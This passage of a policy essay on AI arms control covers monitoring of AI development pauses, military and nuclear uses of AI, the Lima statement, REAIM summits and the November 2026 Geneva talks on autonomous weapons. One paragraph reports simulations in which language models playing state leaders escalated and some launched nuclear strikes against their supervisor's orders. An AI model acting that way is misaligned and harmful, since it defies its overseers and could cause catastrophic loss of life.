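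In the calibrated example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to under six after two years. This shorter warning makes cheating more attractive, so the countries need more monitoring to deter it. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Joint safety research would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods.

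These dates are illustrative and may be too optimistic, because Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. Whatever the exact figures, an agreement that holds when states sign it can fail later even if neither side changes its aims, so it needs stronger monitoring or regular renegotiation.

### From developing AI to using it in war

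Fudenberg and Koh think their models may also apply to competition between the United States and China. The models fit most military uses of AI much less well, because they assume developers hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin them too. Mistakes by targeting software usually kill people on the other side. The strike on the school at Minab killed Iranian children and did comparatively little harm to the United States. An army that suffers little from its own errors has a low *h*, and only racing is stable when *h* is low.

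Some uses do carry a shared risk. If two neighbours automate their air defences and a false alarm starts a war, both suffer, and a mistake with nuclear weapons could destroy both countries. On these models, rivals are most likely to agree on limits in such cases.

Secrecy is a bigger problem in military use than in development. A company that races in secret eventually releases a product, but an army can install an automatic firing mode and keep it hidden until a war. However, an army that has built and tested its own automatic mode, but keeps it switched off, could turn it on within hours of discovering that its enemy had done so. That makes it less dangerous to keep an agreement with an untrustworthy rival. It also means the agreement restrains automatic fire in peacetime and in crises, but probably not in a long war.

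### Human control of nuclear weapons

The danger that military AI poses to all sides is clearest in nuclear command. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding and did not provide for inspections.

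A promise like this may hold without inspections because neither government gains much by secretly letting a computer order a launch, so *G* in the inspection formula is small. The main exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders. Fear of such an attack led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were killed. By most accounts, a few officers still had to make the final decision.

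The Lima statement also leaves open how much AI can do before a person decides. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning depends on the systems that detect missiles, judge whether they are real and list the options. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through a shared command network that uses AI to organise and analyse information. The plan includes nuclear command and communications. A human could give the order and still rely completely on an AI system's mistaken assessment.

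Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were simulations, and nobody has proposed giving such a model authority to launch. The results are a reason to keep language models out of the advice a president receives in a crisis, but no current agreement requires this.

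### Declarations, summits and a dialogue

The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that provision from the revised version in November 2023.

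The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It probably helps armies compare their methods if they already want to be careful, but it has less influence over a government that changes its mind. The United States wrote the declaration, yet Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum treats testing mainly as an obstacle.

A series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has addressed similar issues, with declining support from the great powers. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed plan that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was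 among the 35.

The United States and China have continued to talk directly. After Trump and Xi met at a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, Lawder and Chiacu reported.

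"Involved" is a weak word, since an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets is involved in every strike. The incident channel may be more useful. If an autonomous ship or cyber agent did something its owner had not intended, a quick explanation could keep the other side from treating it as an attack. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures like this, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits, because governments may not be ready for full arms control. These measures also largely avoid Coe and Vaynman's problem, because each side decides what to reveal.

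### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014.

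Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Earlier drafts of their text would have prohibited autonomous weapons that no commander could use in line with the laws of war. The drafts would also have limited which types of target other autonomous weapons could attack, and how long and over what area they could operate.

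Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to allow one year to turn these elements into a treaty. Verity Coyle, a campaigner at Human Rights Watch, accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to block progress (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year.

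When the conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press reported that around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for obstruction, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from formally reviewing the convention, and states excluded campaigners and other observers from many of the discussions.

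Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates settled on a compromise. Anews reports that the experts will continue developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they are due to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity.

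Russia, the United States and Israel could have blocked further work on a text on autonomous weapons, but they agreed to it. None of them promised to accept binding rules, however, and armies may use these weapons much more widely by 2028. Activists cited by the Associated Press say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. Wider use may make limits harder to agree on, since states gave up blinding lasers before any army relied on them.

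### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty point out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Russia has long argued at the Geneva talks that these rules are enough and that states should not regulate weapons they cannot define.

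In a 2018 paper for the talks, American officials also argued that autonomy could save civilians, because smarter weapons could hit targets more precisely and deactivate themselves when they missed. They said a ban would discourage such improvements. A Pentagon directive, as revised in 2023, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On this view, national rules can adapt to new technology more easily than a treaty.

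The strongest reply is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC argues that this makes the existing rules difficult to follow, because a commander cannot weigh the harm an attack would do to civilians without knowing its target. The UN human rights office has also raised concerns about who would be accountable. Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate would make its effects easier to predict, but existing law does not spell them out.

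The objection about definitions is weaker now that the experts have agreed on elements of an instrument, but states can still disagree about which weapons it should cover. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that combine several features, including being impossible to stop after launch, and few armies would want such a weapon.

The American argument that autonomy makes weapons more precise is partly right. Guided drones in Ukraine seem to hit more often, but a person chooses their targets. Better guidance is a reason not to ban all autonomy, but it does not show that software should choose whom to attack. States already had general rules against unnecessary suffering when they banned blinding lasers, but they still found a specific ban useful because it drew a clear line.

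A new treaty on autonomous weapons would not make it easier to tell whether a weapon needs human approval to attack. It might also miss much of the harm that AI contributes to in war. For example, it would not have covered the strike at Minab, where American planners chose the targets with help from software.

### A treaty without the major powers

States that want binding rules could leave the consensus system and negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty. Stop Killer Robots suggested this route before the Geneva conference. States took it in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty and the General Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China joined seven years later, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying.

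In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out the United States, Russia and Israel would not restrain the armies most likely to use them first. But it would still give many smaller countries a reason not to buy such weapons, and companies in member states might have to stop making parts for them. The UN human rights office fears that these weapons will spread to armed groups and criminals, and a treaty could slow that spread. Buyers and parts makers matter more than they did for nuclear weapons, because autonomous weapons are cheap and use many commercial components.

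The risk of joining a ban on autonomous weapons would depend on a country's neighbours. New Zealand could join at little risk, but Poland, which left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia, would probably not promise to give up weapons that Russia was free to use. Countries in Poland's position would find a narrower ban easier to accept and keep. A ban on weapons that select individual people to attack, for example, would still let Poland automate its defences against missiles and drones, which a ban on all autonomous weapons would prohibit.

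Leaving Geneva could also remove pressure on the major powers, which might stop negotiating once the other states had their own treaty. But states do not have to choose yet. They could prepare a text in the General Assembly while the experts continue their work, which would make it harder for the major powers to delay beyond 2028.
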